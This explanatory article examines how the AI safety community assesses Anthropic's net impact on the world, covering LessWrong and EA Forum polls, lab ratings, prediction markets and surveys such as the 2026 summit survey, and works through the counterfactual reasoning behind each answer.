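# What the AI safety community thinks of Anthropic's net impact: polls and public statements

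## What "net positive" means and who is being asked

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because they wanted a company that put safety first, and they have since built some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. The AI safety community, meaning the people who work on, fund or regularly write about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, has argued ever since over whether this made the world safer or more dangerous. Some of its members provided the company's first funding. Some now think Anthropic is the best of the leading developers, while others think it has brought disaster closer. Forum polls, surveys and public statements record the disagreement, but the answers depend a good deal on what people had in mind when they answered.

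### The company

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Seven people, all formerly of OpenAI, are now considered founders, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

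Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first round of $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). He has long funded work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. He is the largest donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and treats AI as one of its main concerns. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested too, though he came from outside these circles. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then another of EA's big donors, led the second round, when Anthropic had around 40 employees.

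Dario Amodei's statement in the 2021 announcement already gave the goal as "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy, though it expected to concentrate on research at first. The fuller justification came two years later. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) the founders wrote that a major reason for having the company at all was that safety research needs "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. They gave four grounds:

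- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

They also acknowledged that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

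On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. This was the biggest share offering on record and the first by a major AI lab, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good, and in its filing for the offering it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

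Dario Amodei had called that autumn for the whole industry to slow down. On the day of the listing, Huamani reports, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had read the filing closely and come away with a different impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company would let independent evaluators work inside it, but would not carry out the rest of the slowdown unless its competitors did the same. He also took the core of the business plan to be AI that improves AI, and expected the founders to keep control indefinitely through a special class of share.

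### A difference between two worlds

Anthropic's net impact is the difference between how well things go with Anthropic in the world, counting all its effects, and how well they would have gone without it. People can observe only the world with Anthropic, so they have to imagine the counterfactual, and they imagine it differently.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the usual arguments for and against Anthropic in November 2025, when he left the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy to join the company. In its favour, he listed things a leading AI developer is unusually well placed to do, such as setting good examples in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. Against it, he listed shorter timelines, risky development and deployment, and a worse race, in which each competitor feels pressure to move faster and take more risk. He judged Anthropic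 "net positive in expectation", but said he was less sure of this than he would like.

"In expectation" means on average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Anthropic could therefore be net positive in expectation and still end up causing a disaster.

Poll questions rarely describe the alternative world against which net impact is measured. In *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, a poll on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, users could agree or disagree that "Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation", but they had to supply the alternative themselves. An item in another LessWrong poll did specify one. Users voted on whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind was net positive compared with a world in which a time-travelling activist successfully pays the founders $10 billion to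 drop their plans and leave the industry for 30 years. The scenario is a joke, but it is precise about the founders leaving AI altogether, which is very different from the Amodeis staying at OpenAI.

Whether someone considers Anthropic net positive can depend on what they compare it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% in the actual world. They think it would be 33% if Anthropic had never existed and only OpenAI and Google had led the field, because the leaders would have been less careful. They think it would be 27% if the safety community had instead refused to back any lab, because the race would have been slower.

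| World (invented numbers) | Chance of catastrophe | Anthropic's effect against this world |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | 30% | |
| Only OpenAI and Google lead | 33% | 3 points better |
| Safety community backs no lab, slower race | 27% | 3 points worse |

So the same person can arrive at +3 or −3, and honestly vote either way, without changing their beliefs about Anthropic's conduct, its research or the danger of AI.

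Most people will not be certain which alternative would have come about. Let *q* be the probability that OpenAI and Google would have led, with the risk at 33%, and 1 − *q* the probability that the race would have slowed, with the risk at 27%. The expected benefit of Anthropic, in percentage points, is then

3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 3,

which is positive when *q* is above one half and negative when it is below. Two people who share all three risk figures, one with *q* at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, come out at +0.6 and −0.6. They would land on opposite sides of a poll over a fairly small difference about how the industry would have developed.

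The overall level of risk, on the other hand, matters less than one might expect. Add 20 points to every row of the table and the differences stay where they were. A person who thinks catastrophe more likely than not can therefore approve of Anthropic, and a person who thinks it unlikely can wish that nobody had founded it. (The example also leaves out everything except catastrophe. A full count would include the medical and economic benefits of AI, and its possible use by authoritarian governments.)

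*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the company as making a "calculated bet" that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. Anyone who accepts that premise is comparing the actual world with something like the 33% row, while someone who thinks the backing of safety-minded people helped bring about powerful AI is comparing it with the 27% row. Supporters and critics dispute which comparison is right.

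### Five questions that sound alike

A remark for or against Anthropic may answer any of five related questions, but a yes to one does not settle the others.

One question is whether founding Anthropic was good. Answering it means comparing everything that followed from the founding in 2021, including the company's research, its products and its competition with OpenAI, with what the founders and investors would have done instead. The invented example above is about this question.

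*Is its continued existence good?* This question compares a world where Anthropic continues with one where it closes now, and both have the same past. If Anthropic helped to start a race, closing it today would not undo that, and many of its employees and customers would presumably go to its rivals. Someone can therefore think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and also that closing it would make things worse. Someone can also think that Anthropic did more good than harm as a small laboratory but will do more harm than good as a trillion-dollar company that hopes to automate AI research. Carlsmith was answering something close to this question when he imagined the present AI landscape with and without Anthropic and reported, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case", though his answer is easy to misread as a verdict on the company's founding in 2021.

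*Is it better than rival labs?* The answer ranks Anthropic against other companies but doesn't establish that its net impact is positive, since the least harmful of several harmful companies is still harmful. Carlsmith was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors, because he thought its attitude to safety was better. A firm opponent of all frontier labs could agree with that comparison. Being better than rivals improves Anthropic's net impact to the extent that it takes business, staff or influence that a worse company would otherwise have had. It helps much less if Anthropic mainly adds another competitor to the race.

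The question *Is it good to work there on safety?* is about one person's job. The comparison is with what that person, and whoever would have filled the post instead, would otherwise have done. Carlsmith treats this separately from whether Anthropic is net good, which was "not a decisive crux" for him provided that his own work there was net good. He says he knows people who do good safety work at institutions he thinks are much likelier to be net negative. He also lists drawbacks that would apply even if Anthropic were good for the world: it may already employ too many of the field's best people, employees may speak less freely, pay and shares may bias their judgement, and each new hire gives the company some credibility on safety. Other people link the two questions. One employee's list of reasons to quit began with coming to think that Anthropic was bad for the world on net.

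*Is it good to work there on capabilities?* Capabilities work makes models more powerful rather than safer. Someone who does it at Anthropic helps the company keep up with or overtake its competitors, so the case for the job depends heavily on the belief that a strong Anthropic is good for the world. A critic who rejects that belief may still tolerate safety research at the company while urging people to refuse capabilities jobs. Supporters can approve of a capabilities job at Anthropic and object to the same job at OpenAI.

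Anthropic's own classification of its research shows that the line between safety and capabilities jobs is blurry. In 2023 it divided its research into three areas: capabilities, meaning work that makes systems better at tasks in general; "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", meaning tests of whether those methods work. The middle area includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models better behaved and much easier to sell. The founders acknowledged that the safety community often debates whether it "really" was safety research, and said they believed it was. Someone who disagrees will count many of Anthropic's "safety" staff as capabilities staff, and will answer a poll about safety jobs accordingly.

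### Who makes up the safety community

Two beliefs seem to shape people's answers more than anything they know about Anthropic in particular. One is about how hard alignment is, meaning getting an advanced AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Anthropic described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, there is little risk of catastrophe from a safety failure, and what the company does matters much less. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it, and a laboratory doing safety research at the frontier has the most to offer. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the company's job would be to gather the evidence, warn others and help stop the development of dangerous AI. The founders added that the most pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one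 until very powerful systems exist. A reader who is confident that the pessimistic scenario is true will see little use in a company that has to build such systems to find out which scenario it is in.

The other belief is about whether anyone can halt AI development. Carlsmith distinguishes "capability restraint", meaning every way of slowing or stopping frontier development, from "safety progress", meaning learning how to make frontier systems safe. He wants both and argues that restraint gives safety progress more time, but he would not rely entirely on a very long or indefinite global pause. People who think such a pause is achievable have a much stronger reason to object to a company whose existence adds to the race.

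The community is far from uniform on either point. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees. One commenter on the results listed six groups that a survey of the whole field would have to cover, including the EA-aligned circle that most attendees came from. The beliefs in the table are broad tendencies, and every group has members who would reject the ones listed for it.

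| Group | How hard is alignment? | Is a halt feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| EA-aligned organisations: funders, research groups and shared offices such as Constellation and Trajan House | Hard, but research and good policy have a real chance | Some slowdown perhaps; too unlikely to be the only plan |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its allies, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka | Far beyond present methods, which would lead to human extinction if used to build superintelligence | Difficult, but possible if governments grasp the danger, and the main hope |
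| Pause AI, a protest movement | Unsolved, and nobody should gamble on solving it in time | Yes, through public pressure and international agreement |
| Academic machine learning researchers, such as Dan Hendrycks | Views vary widely; many treat it as a set of engineering problems | No common view; more interest in standards and regulation |
| Sociopolitical safety: people who study how AI systems, companies and states interact | Aligning each system separately would leave much of the danger in place | Depends on the institutions they study; no common view |
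| Anthropic | Unknown, anywhere from easy to impossible | Not by one company alone; a slowdown has to cover the industry |

Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, so someone from the MIRI side is in charge of one of the main places where the community debates Anthropic. The commenter had reservations about two of the labels. They said that sociopolitical safety was not yet well defined, and that the people around Anthropic did not necessarily share a coherent worldview, although they were more favourable to racing than the EA-aligned group.

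People also move between these groups and keep their opinions. Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. When he joined, he described himself as "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than what he took to be the median view among the company's leaders and staff. About two months later, *Claude's Constitution* listed him as one of its two lead authors. A survey that sorted people by employer would count him under Anthropic, while one that sorted them by belief might well place him in the EA-aligned group. Some people in the community would not count any Anthropic employee as a member.

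## Forum polls on Anthropic and on working for AI labs

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models, which it presented as an advance on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Later that month LessWrong users voted on whether Anthropic had been good for the world. In 2025 a few LessWrong users tried to score the leading labs numerically, and that August readers of LessWrong and of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, voted on which jobs at AI companies are acceptable. The August polls drew between 27 and 39 votes each, so a handful of people could have changed any of the results.

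### The LessWrong poll of March 2024

*Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* was a comment thread that the site's developers had restyled to look like a poll. Each statement was a separate comment, and any user could add one. Readers clicked "agree" or "disagree" under each statement, and everyone could see who had clicked what. Readers could also upvote a statement, which raises its karma, to show that they wanted to read a discussion of it, even if they disagreed with it.

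The organisers wanted topics for debate, so statements that split readers evenly suited them better than ones nearly everyone accepted. They did not need a representative sample of voters.

Karma is also a poor guide to how many people took part. LessWrong gives more weight to established users' votes and lets anyone cast a "strong" vote, so at one point the thread itself had 53 karma from 13 votes. One user thought the number of votes was low because people were going straight to the statements and forgetting to upvote the thread.

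This was the forum's third poll of this kind. In a comment on the first, *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* (2023), one user asked for all statements to be collected before voting began, because the early ones got more readers. The same user wanted the site to hide other people's votes from readers until they had voted, and admitted it was hard not to be swayed by the totals and by particular names. The 2024 poll adopted neither change. Before voting on Anthropic, readers could see the votes of people they admired or might one day want a job from.

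The central statement was the one on whether Anthropic had been net positive in expectation. A person could think that Anthropic had probably done good and still disagree with this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 60% chance that the company has lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a 40% chance that it has raised the risk by 3 points. The expected benefit is

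0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points,

so they should click "disagree". A click also says nothing about confidence. Under the 2023 poll one user put the chance that effective altruism had been net negative at about 52%, with wide error bars. Someone that unsure about Anthropic would count for exactly as much as someone with no doubts at all.

Other statements dealt with parts of the same question. It is tempting to treat them as substitutes for it, but someone who thought Anthropic net positive could consistently have agreed with every one of these:

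| Statement, paraphrased | Why a supporter of Anthropic might agree |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, in expectation, brought superintelligent AI closer | Its safety research and influence could be worth more than the lost time |
| Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk | One bad decision need not outweigh everything else the company has done |
| Marketing Claude 3 as a significant advance on GPT-4 worsened the race, whether or not it was one | The objection is to the marketing |
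| There is a better than 10% chance that safety tests will one day lead Anthropic to pause development | A company willing to pause is a large part of what supporters hope for |
| An AI trained in Anthropic's way is welcome near the frontier, even if later AIs arrive sooner because of it | This is close to the case for Anthropic itself |

Among opponents, one commenter thought Anthropic had "caused a lot of harm" as a main driver of an arms race in AI capabilities, but didn't see Claude 3 as contributing much to it. Another expected Claude 3 to bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months, and suspected that such gains build on each other because each release attracts more investment.

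Users could respond to separate statements that there was a better than 10% chance of any pause prompted by safety evaluations, of one lasting at least six months, and of one lasting at least a year. Another statement was that a six-month pause was more likely than not. A pause of at least a year is also a pause of at least six months, so anyone who accepted the 10% figure for a year should also have accepted it for six months.

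Voters also considered the statement that there was a better than 10% chance of Anthropic halting AI development completely and trying to persuade other organisations to do the same. One voter put the chance above 10% if a complete halt counted as a pause and below 10% if it didn't. Another would not count it as a pause if Anthropic gave up on a product it couldn't make safe and started scaling up a different kind of model. They would count it if the company stopped all new capability development and let somebody else race ahead, even if it kept improving its existing products. Two people with the same expectations of Anthropic could easily have voted differently because they defined a pause differently.

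One poll statement was that Anthropic staff had told prospective employees, collaborators and funders that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier with a product launch. A reader objected that the important word "meaningfully" was missing before "advance". The person who wrote the statement added it, remarking that it had seemed fairly non-specific, and the reader changed their vote from no to yes. The final list contained one version with "meaningfully" and another in which the commitment ruled out any advance. Another commenter thought it very likely that staff had spoken of not advancing AI capabilities, but did not think they had promised to withhold products.

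Text copies of the thread include the statements and the discussion but not the vote counts, so they don't show whether a majority thought Anthropic was net positive. The only hint of a result is about Claude 3. A commenter who considered its deployment "fine" noted that the comment saying so had received many agreement votes, and that many voters had disagreed with the statement that Claude 3 had increased AI risk. The commenter gave no figures, was on the side that was ahead, and wrote while voting was still open. If the remark is accurate, most voters were relaxed about that one release. It doesn't show what they thought of Anthropic's net impact, since the commenter who blamed Anthropic for the arms race was also fairly relaxed about Claude 3.

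### Scoring the labs by influence per dollar

In 2025 a LessWrong user asked others to rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta AI. The user had been out of touch with the debate and used to think of Anthropic as "quite in sync" with people worried about existential risk. The ratings measured each lab's influence on the future per dollar it spends, with the worst lab set at −100. A lab half as bad would score −50, and a lab that did half as much good as the worst one did harm would score +50.

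This has an advantage over an agree/disagree vote. Zero marks the border between harm and benefit, so a single number shows both whether someone thinks a lab is net positive and how they think it compares with its rivals. The user also saw that small labs could score very badly per dollar, because a new lab does some harm by adding a competitor, however little it spends. They suggested imagining all the labs at the same size.

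Only two people gave assessments relevant to the scale, and both rated Anthropic below zero. One gave a median guess of −75 for Anthropic if an average company is at −100. This person thought most AI companies care perhaps 10% as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic 15%. They thought Anthropic was making things worse on net by adding to competition, though a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under anybody else's. They also saw a significant chance, below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company in its actual consequences, because its partial concern for safety might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation.

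The other answer came from a member of the team that runs LessWrong, who didn't give a figure for any lab. They said their uncertainty covered orders of magnitude, but "the numbers are all negative". They credited Anthropic with some good research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under control. They also thought that Anthropic gave people who care about existential risk more effective incentives to "sell out" and keep quiet than any other company did, and that in this respect it did more damage than OpenAI.

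A score of −75 rates Anthropic as three quarters as harmful per dollar as the average company, because the respondent put the average company at −100, where the question had put the worst lab. Anthropic would do as much total harm as an average company once it spent a third more (100 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.33). A fast-growing lab could keep the same score, and remain better than its rivals by this measure, while its total harm kept rising.

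Then there is the matter of whose spending Anthropic replaces. Suppose the −75 covers only what Anthropic's own dollar does, and that a share *d* of its spending takes the place of equal spending by an average company at −100. The net effect of an Anthropic dollar is then

−75 + 100*d*,

which is above zero only if *d* is greater than 0.75. On those figures Anthropic would have to draw more than three quarters of its spending away from its competitors before it did any good. The person who gave the −75 had probably allowed for this already, since added competition was their reason for a negative score, but the question didn't tell anyone whether to do so. Another respondent could have meant the same thing and written down a positive number.

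Two replies are too few to count as a poll, but they show that someone can prefer Anthropic to the average lab and still think the world would be better off without it. The −75 roughly measures how far apart those two judgements can be.

### Which jobs are acceptable

In August 2025, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) asked EA Forum readers to place themselves on two scales, one for public policy and one for what individuals may do. Before the polls, people at both extremes of the debate over speeding up or slowing down AI had been accusing effective altruists of being at the opposite extreme.

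The personal scale had eleven positions. The most permissive was that it is acceptable to do capabilities work at a "less safe" lab for its direct impact. Next came the same work at a "safer" lab, then capabilities jobs taken for career benefits or to earn money for donations. After these came safety work at a less safe lab, safety work at a safer lab, investing in AI companies, paying for AI, and using only free AI. The last two positions were refusing to use AI at all and accepting only work on pausing AI or donations towards that goal.

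There were 27 votes. Denkenberger gave the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| View | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of job at an AI lab is acceptable | 67–74% | 18–20 |
| of whom: capabilities work is acceptable | about half | 9 or 10 |
| of whom: only safety work is acceptable | about half | 9 or 10 |
| Investing in AI companies is not acceptable | 26% | 7 |
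| Paying for AI is not acceptable | about 15% | 4 |
| Using AI at all is not acceptable | about 7% | 2 |

The top figure is a range because voters could place themselves between two positions. Denkenberger concluded that the median effective altruist probably thinks safety work in the labs is acceptable. That is a fair reading, but the votes are less favorable to Anthropic on capabilities work, which it needs many people to do. Only 9 or 10 of the 27 voters accepted such work at a safer lab, and close to two thirds did not.

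The poll didn't name any lab. Many voters presumably thought of Anthropic as the "safer" one, but someone who thinks its reputation for safety is undeserved might have grouped it with the others. How each vote applies to Anthropic therefore depends on how that voter ranked the companies.

Accepting a safety job at a lab also does not amount to approving of the lab. Denkenberger commented that a safety-minded person who joins a less safe lab to do safety work has a net positive counterfactual impact, despite some risk that the job corrupts their values. By that reasoning, a safety job may be more worthwhile at a worse company. Another voter suggested that someone might join a less safe lab and later become a whistleblower. The word "OK" lowers the bar further because, as a voter called Jason pointed out, it made the question about what is ethically permissible rather than what would be best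 to do. Denkenberger thought this might be why voters were more tolerant of individuals who speed up AI than of policies that do so.

The figure of 26% against investing is probably too low. The poll used a single scale that put investing closer to the cautious end than any lab job, so a person who chose "safety work at a safer lab" as their limit appears to accept investing too. Jason chose that limit but explained that he did *not* think investing was acceptable. Nobody can tell how many of the other safety-only voters agreed with him. If all 9 or 10 did, opposition to investing would rise from 7 votes to 16 or 17, a majority.

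A twin poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, gives some evidence that Jason's view was common. It listed the same positions as separate statements, so users could approve of safety jobs and reject investing without having to choose a single point on a scale. About 30 people voted. They agreed relatively strongly that safety jobs are acceptable at both safer and less safe labs, and that it is acceptable to pay for AI but not to invest in it.

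Neither poll distinguished helping to found a small laboratory in 2021, partly to influence it, from investing in the industry in 2025. The LessWrong voters' disapproval of investing therefore isn't a judgement on Anthropic's early backers, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz.

### Slowing down, and what it means for Anthropic

The EA Forum's policy scale had 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It received 39 votes. Five people wanted nobody ever to build AGI, ten wanted some form of pause now, and eight wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Twelve preferred other kinds of regulation, two were neutral, and two wanted to speed up AI at a safe American lab.

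Of the 39 voters, 23 (59%) favoured at least a conditional pause. The eighth position on the scale was a "responsible scaling policy or similar", Anthropic's term for its rules on what safeguards it needs before training or releasing stronger models. So most of these voters wanted to go well beyond the kind of self-regulation Anthropic is known for.

They were not necessarily against the company. Carlsmith wanted more restraint and joined Anthropic anyway, and Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown a year after the poll. The LessWrong results are more informative because users voted on each policy separately. They most strongly supported pausing AI now if the pause was global. Support for a pause by one country alone was close to zero, and users strongly opposed never building AGI. People with those views want a general agreement. They might think it pointless for Anthropic to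 stop by itself, or they might think Anthropic makes the agreement harder to reach, and the poll does not distinguish between these positions.

Voters had different reasons for similar positions. Søren Elverlin wanted to slow AI down because "otherwise I expect AI will kill us". A user called Arepo weakly favoured moderate regulation but thought effective altruists greatly overstated the risk of extinction. After voting, Arepo noticed several conditional pauses further along the scale that they would also support, such as one after a major disaster, so their vote probably understated their support for a pause. At the other end, Matthew Barnett chose no regulation and no subsidy, and accepted capabilities work even at a less safe lab. He regarded this as a temporary policy for existing systems, whose risks he compared to those of smartphones.

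Denkenberger also offered a calculation that helps with one of the LessWrong statements from 2024, that Anthropic had brought superintelligence closer. Waiting for AI has a cost if nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers might destroy humanity in the meantime and a superintelligence would put an end to them. Let the yearly risk from those other dangers be *b*, the risk from AI if it arrives now *r*₀, and the risk from AI after a delay of *T* years *r*ₜ. For small risks, the delay is worthwhile if

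*r*ₜ + *bT* < *r*₀.

In Denkenberger's example, the risk from other causes (*b*) is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI without a delay (*r*₀) is 10%. Waiting ten years then adds about 1 percentage point of other risk, so the delay makes sense if it would bring the risk from AI below 9%.

The same calculation can be applied in reverse to a company that speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. On these figures, bringing it forward by one year avoids 0.1 points of other risk, but does harm overall if researchers and governments would have used that year to reduce the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points. Anyone who thinks safety research is making progress, as Anthropic's founders do, can easily believe that a year would achieve that. If they also accept the figures and agree that Anthropic has hastened superintelligence, they should count this as a harm and look for a larger benefit elsewhere.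 Critics in the comments disputed Denkenberger's starting assumption. Michael Dickens thought it very unclear whether AI would lower or raise the other risks, and suggested that widely available AI tools could make biological weapons easier to build.

All of these results come from a few dozen people who chose to vote. Denkenberger cited the results to dispute a claim that most of effective altruism wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". The person who had made the claim replied that the voters included no large donors and nobody from the movement's main funder.

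### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on a future event, and the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. LessWrong users asked for markets on some of the 2024 statements, especially those about a pause, and one user created some. There seems to be no market on Anthropic's net impact. It is harder to bet on than a pause, which outsiders can hope to observe, because nobody will ever observe the world without Anthropic.

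The nearest equivalent is on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Ihor Kendiukhov created a market there on which organisation would be mainly responsible for the AI if AI wiped out humanity. In *AI Doom Markets*, he said that if he had to choose, he would pick Anthropic, because it looked likely to be the first to start a process in which AI improves itself. By May 2026, the prices in Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* were 55% for Anthropic, 48% for OpenAI, 35% for Google DeepMind and 28% for xAI.

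These numbers deserve very little weight. Apparently only nine people had traded. The thirteen options added up to more than 350%, although the rules allowed only one answer, the organisation whose system was most responsible. Several of the less popular options had identical prices, which suggests that hardly anyone had traded on them. The market also pays out only if everyone is dead, so no trader could collect on a correct bet.

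Even an active, accurate market on this question would not measure net impact, because a lab's share of the blame depends heavily on how likely it is to build the most powerful system first. In the previous section's invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 30% with Anthropic and 33% if only OpenAI and Google had led. Anthropic's systems could account for more than half of that 30%, and the company would still have reduced the risk by 3 percentage points.

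One EA Forum user polled readers on whether protests against AI had been net positive, negligible or net negative, with the result to settle a prediction market. The same design would work for Anthropic, but traders would be forecasting forum readers' opinions of the company, and a few dozen votes would again decide the outcome.

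## Surveys of researchers and leaders, and expert gradings

The forum polls reached whoever happened to be reading, whereas the organisers of a survey can choose whom to ask, such as alignment researchers or the heads of organisations, and report how many replied. Several such surveys exist, but none seems to have included a question about whether Anthropic has made the world safer or more dangerous. Their questions covered how large the risk is, when advanced AI will arrive, where money should go and what mistakes the field has made. The nearest thing to an expert verdict on the company is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, but these cover safety practices, not net impact.

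### What the surveys covered

Rob Bensinger sent an early survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, to about 117 people working on AI risk, including MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI, and 44 replied. He asked only two questions, one about existential risk from too little technical safety research and one about existential risk from misaligned AI, and neither concerned the companies building AI.

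AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes broader surveys from 2024 of about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers, some of them Anthropic employees, on subjects from personality to research priorities. The alignment researchers generally doubted that current work would solve alignment before AGI arrived. They also rejected the idea that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive, though they expected their colleagues to accept it. Berg, who worked on the surveys, added that these researchers broadly supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

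Someone with all three opinions could either support or oppose Anthropic. A company that does both kinds of research is easier to defend if the two can go together, but another fast-growing developer is harder to defend if development should slow dramatically.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about the sources of their disagreement over existential risk, not about Anthropic's impact. Reader surveys are larger but mostly concern the readers themselves. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports responses from 5,975 readers of a blog popular in the community. Its highlights cover Long COVID, architecture and the right sentence for shoplifters, but not AI companies. An unofficial LessWrong survey for 2024 had 279 respondents, half as many as the year before.

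Experts will answer a question about net effects when asked. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, asked 47 people about a call for grant proposals because sharing information about AI capabilities has risks as well as benefits. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. More than a third felt torn or found the question complicated. Open Philanthropy concluded that 97% would not vote to stop the call, which counts the four who had no idea as not objecting.

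That majority would have held even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, with 25 of 47 (53%) in favour. A survey on Anthropic would probably be much closer. If 18 of 30 respondents called the company net positive and 17 people didn't answer, the true share among the 47 could be anywhere from 38% to 74%.

### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people due to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or higher. Half expected AGI by 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

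These numbers say little about Anthropic, whose net impact depends on how much it *changes* the risk.

The questions about resources come a bit closer. Respondents rated whether each area should get much less (−2) or much more (+2) than it does now:

| Area | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| "Better futures", meaning work on making the future good as well as avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
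| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

On the first of these, 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more. Someone worried about human takeover might want a safety-minded company to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, or might see a company whose founders expect to keep control of very powerful AI as part of the danger. No survey question separated these two views.

The slightly negative rating for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. The rating is also hard to interpret. One commenter suspected that some respondents had weighed areas against each other under a fixed budget, while others had voted for more of everything.

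Respondents could also choose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that most deserved significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. People who highly value technical work may still prefer to put new money elsewhere, especially if large companies are already paying for it, so this result doesn't imply a low opinion of Anthropic's research.

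One respondent did comment on the field's relationship with the labs, though without singling out Anthropic. They wrote that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs, which is fine", but that the field should be doing more than that. According to the memos attendees wrote for the event, the field lacks talent more than money. If so, sending many trainees to the labs leaves fewer people for other work, which is a drawback even for someone who approves of the jobs those trainees take.

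The same memos showed broad agreement that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight and stronger governance. Attendees disagreed about whether using AI to automate alignment research is a viable strategy, and some asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. The disagreement is relevant to Anthropic because, on Mowshowitz's reading, the company has built its business plan around AI that improves AI.

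### Whose views the summit represents

The first objection in the comments was that the organisers had selected heavily for people who already shared the outlook of the EA-aligned circle. The commenter estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also described an echo chamber in which prominent people wrote memos urging more attention to human takeover, the organisers put those memos on the reading list, and attendees then said in the survey that human takeover deserved more attention.

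An organiser acknowledged the selection but thought it was fair for an event about existential risk. The commenter who had listed the community's six groups replied that this missed the point, because people outside the EA-aligned circle also care about existential risk. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the other five groups had decent representation.

The organiser had a better answer about the memos. The team had highlighted some at first, but soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos about human takeover ranked well, while some of the team's early picks did not. Many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos. The organiser granted that there was some effect but thought the critic had overstated it. That seems reasonable for the question about priorities, which many attendees would have considered long before the event, but it doesn't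 address who was invited.

For a question about Anthropic, the guest list would matter more. Suppose the summit's circle really is 30% of the field, and that 70% of it would call Anthropic net positive (an invented figure). If a share *s* of everyone else agreed, the share for the whole field would be

0.3 × 70% + 0.7*s*,

which is 21% if nobody else agreed and 91% if everybody did. The groups missing or thinly represented at the summit include some of the company's firmest opponents, so *s* could well be far from 70%.

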